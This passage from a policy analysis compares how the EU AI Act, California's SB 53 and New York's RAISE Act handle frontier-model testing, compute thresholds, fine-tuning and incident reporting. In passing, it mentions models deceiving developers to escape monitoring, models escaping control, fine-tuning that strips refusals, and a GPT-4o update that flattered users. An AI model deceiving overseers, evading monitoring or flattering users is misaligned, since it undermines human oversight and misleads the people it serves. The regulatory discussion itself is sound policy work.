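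Because companies must follow their own frameworks, a company that promises a specific test with a specific threshold is more likely to be penalized for breaking its promise than one with a vague framework. New York's text requires the framework to describe the company's methods "in detail", which may reduce this problem a little.

Both states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The prohibition could plausibly cover a company that tested 50 versions of a model for help with bioweapons and published the lowest score as typical. It wouldn't cover Meta's Arena score for Llama 4, which didn't concern catastrophic risk.

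The public sees only part of the evidence. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, though they must describe and justify the redactions. Large developers must also send summaries of the risks from using their models internally to the state, normally every three months. These summaries and reports of serious incidents are both exempt from public records laws. The incident reports are due within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

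The definition of an incident is narrow. Besides catastrophes, it covers injuries caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and may not have qualified.

### How far fine-tuning falls below the EU's line

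Under the EU guidelines, a customer that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission uses computing power, or compute, as an indicator of such a change. The customer generally becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24.

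Customers often don't know how much compute the original model took to train. If they can't estimate it, they use 3.3 × 10^24 for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models.

For many language models, the guidelines approximate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. By this formula, 10^25 operations are enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens.

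Suppose a hospital fine-tunes that model on 15,000 examples of 500 tokens each and goes through the set three times. The model processes 22.5 million tokens, so the hospital uses

6 × 10^11 × 2.25 × 10^7 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 operations.

The threshold is about 250,000 times higher, so the hospital would need some 3.7 billion examples to reach it. With LoRA, it would be slightly further away, because the program can skip the updates to the original weights, which are roughly a third of the computation.

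Other reasonable assumptions give much the same answer. The number of parameters cancels out, so the comparison depends only on how many tokens each stage of training used. With examples ten times as long, the hospital would still be about 25,000 times below the threshold.

Yet fine-tuning on this scale, or on far less data, can weaken a model's refusals. Compute indicates reasonably well how much a model could have learned, but it is a very poor guide to whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

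The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. Because the threshold is only an indicator, the Commission could in principle decide that a much smaller modification had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. But its *General FAQ* says that companies that modify a model become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and gives the one-third threshold as the test. A company that fine-tuned away a model's refusals could reasonably cite that answer to argue that it had not become a provider.

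Where the fine-tuning takes place may also matter. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that control over the weights may help determine who has modified a model, for example when a customer fine-tunes it through an online service. If the hospital used OpenAI's service and OpenAI counted as the modifier, the fine-tuned version would be part of OpenAI's model, and OpenAI would have to assess its systemic risks. If the hospital downloaded an open model and fine-tuned it on its own computers, the hospital would probably have no duties as a model provider.

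The original developer may still have some responsibility. The Commission chose the one-third line because a developer can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the systemic risk. This implies that developers can foresee the effects of smaller ones, including the well-documented loss of refusals, and should allow for them when they assess the original model. This isn't explicit in the guidelines, and it would be useful for the AI Office to clarify it.

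Customers are even further from being covered by the American laws. These define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a model. That threshold is about 7 million times what the hospital used.

### When developers change their own models

The one-third threshold doesn't apply to a developer's own updates. In the EU, a model remains the same model whatever its developer does to it after the main training run starts, including fine-tuning and compression. The developer must assess systemic risk throughout the model's life, with fuller assessments at intervals and before key decisions. It can't avoid assessing an update by calling it minor, but it has a lot of discretion over how thoroughly to test each update.

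California and New York require a new report when a developer releases a "substantially modified" model. The developer decides what counts as substantial and must explain in its framework how it decides, so a company could count only gains in capability. Under such a rule, OpenAI's GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users would probably not have required a new report. Even if it had, the report might not have mentioned flattery, because the required report covers catastrophic risk.

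### Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below the American threshold

A threshold of 10^26 operations now misses some of the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released this year used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. According to a clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, and many of the models used "considerably less".

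SB 53 also counts compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so these models were apparently not frontier models under California law. If so, SB 53 didn't require Anthropic to publish risk assessments for most of its 2026 releases, and Anthropic published them voluntarily. This is uncertain because Anthropic may not have counted compute exactly as the law does. SB 53 doesn't specify, for instance, whether to include compute used to generate training data.

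Some of SB 53's duties would still apply to Anthropic. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained or started to train at least one model above the threshold, and Kaplan's "most" suggests that Anthropic has. Anthropic would then need a framework, but only for its models above the threshold. California encourages but doesn't require it to report incidents involving smaller models. The protection for employees who report dangers is broader, because it covers catastrophic risks from any of the company's foundation models.

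EU law has better coverage. Its compute threshold is ten times lower, and crossing it only creates a presumption of systemic risk. A model also has systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, however little compute its training used, and the Commission can designate models itself. A developer may contest the classification, but it bears the burden of proof and can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe. A Claude model that advanced the frontier would almost certainly be covered.

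Even the EU's method of counting omits the compute used to train a larger model from which a smaller one learns, though it includes the compute used to generate private training data. A company can therefore train a very large model, use it to train a small one, and release a capable product with a low compute count.

Any fixed compute threshold will also cover fewer models of a given ability as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in about two years. The Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law. California's Department of Technology will review its definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, but can only make recommendations to the legislature.

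Pretraining loss is a possible alternative. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it falls when a developer finds a more efficient method, even if compute stays the same. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies use it to set limits on their own progress, and Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response. But a law that used loss alone would miss gains from reinforcement learning, which teaches models many of the skills that dangerous-capability tests measure.

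### Who answers for the application

The AI Act regulates models separately from the systems people build with them. When OpenAI builds a chatbot on its own model, it has duties for both. When a bank builds an agent on a model it has bought, the developer is responsible for the model and the bank for the agent. The bank is entitled to documentation about the model and can complain to the AI Office if it thinks the developer has broken the rules.

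How much the bank must do depends on the use. For "high-risk" uses, which include credit scoring, hiring and many medical devices, Article 9 requires testing before the system goes on the market, against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. This is much closer to testing a real application than anything the American laws require. An ordinary customer-service chatbot is usually not high-risk and needs no such tests. Under the original Act, most of the high-risk duties were to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until August 2028.

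SB 53 and the RAISE Act impose no duties on companies that only build applications. Both laws define catastrophic risk as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. An AI medical assistant that gave bad advice to thousands of patients, one at a time, would fall outside the definition.

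Those patients might still have a claim under other laws, which both acts leave in place. New York's act also states that a developer may argue that somebody else was responsible for a harm.

In a memo on signing the RAISE Act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), New York's governor accepted that a developer might know little about an incident involving a model modified by an unaffiliated company, and allowed the developer to explain this in its report. But the reporting section of the amended act doesn't mention such models. It covers incidents "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models, which may or may not include versions that someone else has fine-tuned.

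### Arguments for and against these designs

The best argument for compute thresholds is that a company can estimate its compute before training starts, so it knows early which rules will apply. It can't know this early whether a model will cross a threshold based on test results. A threshold relative to the original model's training compute, like the EU's, also treats small and large models alike, because fine-tuning a larger model on the same data takes more compute.

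Sparing small modifiers makes sense too. A Commission spokesperson, quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, said that many European businesses only adapt existing models and "should not be unduly burdened". A hospital that trains a model on letters to patients is very unlikely to teach it to design a pathogen, and most hospitals couldn't test for that well. If every modifier had the full duties of a systemic-risk provider, many would probably give up or produce worthless paperwork.

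Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* defends California's choice to begin with disclosure as a way to build the evidence that later regulation will need, without halting the technology's development. That is a fair reason not to write particular tests into law in 2025, when even the companies couldn't justify many of their own thresholds.

But these arguments support exempting the hospital only from tests for catastrophic risk. A short test on a few hundred unsafe requests would often reveal weakened refusals. None of the three laws requires such a test from a small modifier unless its application is high-risk under EU law. A rule for fine-tuned models in sensitive uses, however much compute the fine-tuning took, would cover the main danger without making the hospital responsible for bioweapons tests.

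### Federal attempts to override the states

A federal law could replace the California and New York rules, and SB 53 expressly gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

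On testing, though, the draft went further than either state. It would require outside audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In exchange, states would lose a lot of their authority.

Congress had not passed a general law on private AI systems by early November. The White House has also tried to block state AI laws without Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has contested every federal move against them since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

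New York opened registration for large developers on 10 November, and a week later its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's own law takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

### Proposals for stricter testing

None of the three laws requires secret test sets or makes companies report every test run, and only the EU gives a regulator a general power to run its own model evaluations. These measures would each address a different weakness.

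A secret test set prevents a developer from training on the questions, but not from training on similar material or submitting many versions and picking the one that scores highest. An independent body would have to hold the questions, limit the number of attempts, and get access to the model.

Guaranteed access would help testers who now depend on a company's goodwill. The AI Office has had the power to evaluate models since August 2026. New York is setting up a research centre with more than 80 researchers to evaluate advanced systems independently and help review companies' frameworks, according to the Chinese-language news report *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026). But the RAISE Act's disclosure and reporting duties don't require companies to give the centre access to models.

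Companies are also offering more access voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to place outside evaluators inside the company with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

Even when an evaluator has very good access, the public may not be able to check much of its work. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could examine the full evidence without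 giving it to competitors.

Reporting all runs, as Singh and colleagues proposed for Arena, would most directly address the selection of flattering results. But it is hard to decide what counts as a run, since developers test checkpoints constantly during training, and a complete list would be long and mostly useless. Medical researchers have a more practical method. They register a trial's design before it starts. Before the evaluation that will support its release decision, a company could register the version, the test and the number of attempts. It would then publish the result whatever it is, along with the number of versions it had already tried. This would take little work and wouldn't reveal any test questions.

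Better tests matter less if a company can release a model that fails them. 張 reports that at a New York City Council hearing in October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not promise that their companies would automatically hold back a model that had not passed independent safety tests. Their reluctance is partly defensible, because a fixed pass mark would give legal force to thresholds that even the people who set them call preliminary. The EU instead lets the Commission judge each case and require a developer to add safeguards or withdraw the model from the market.
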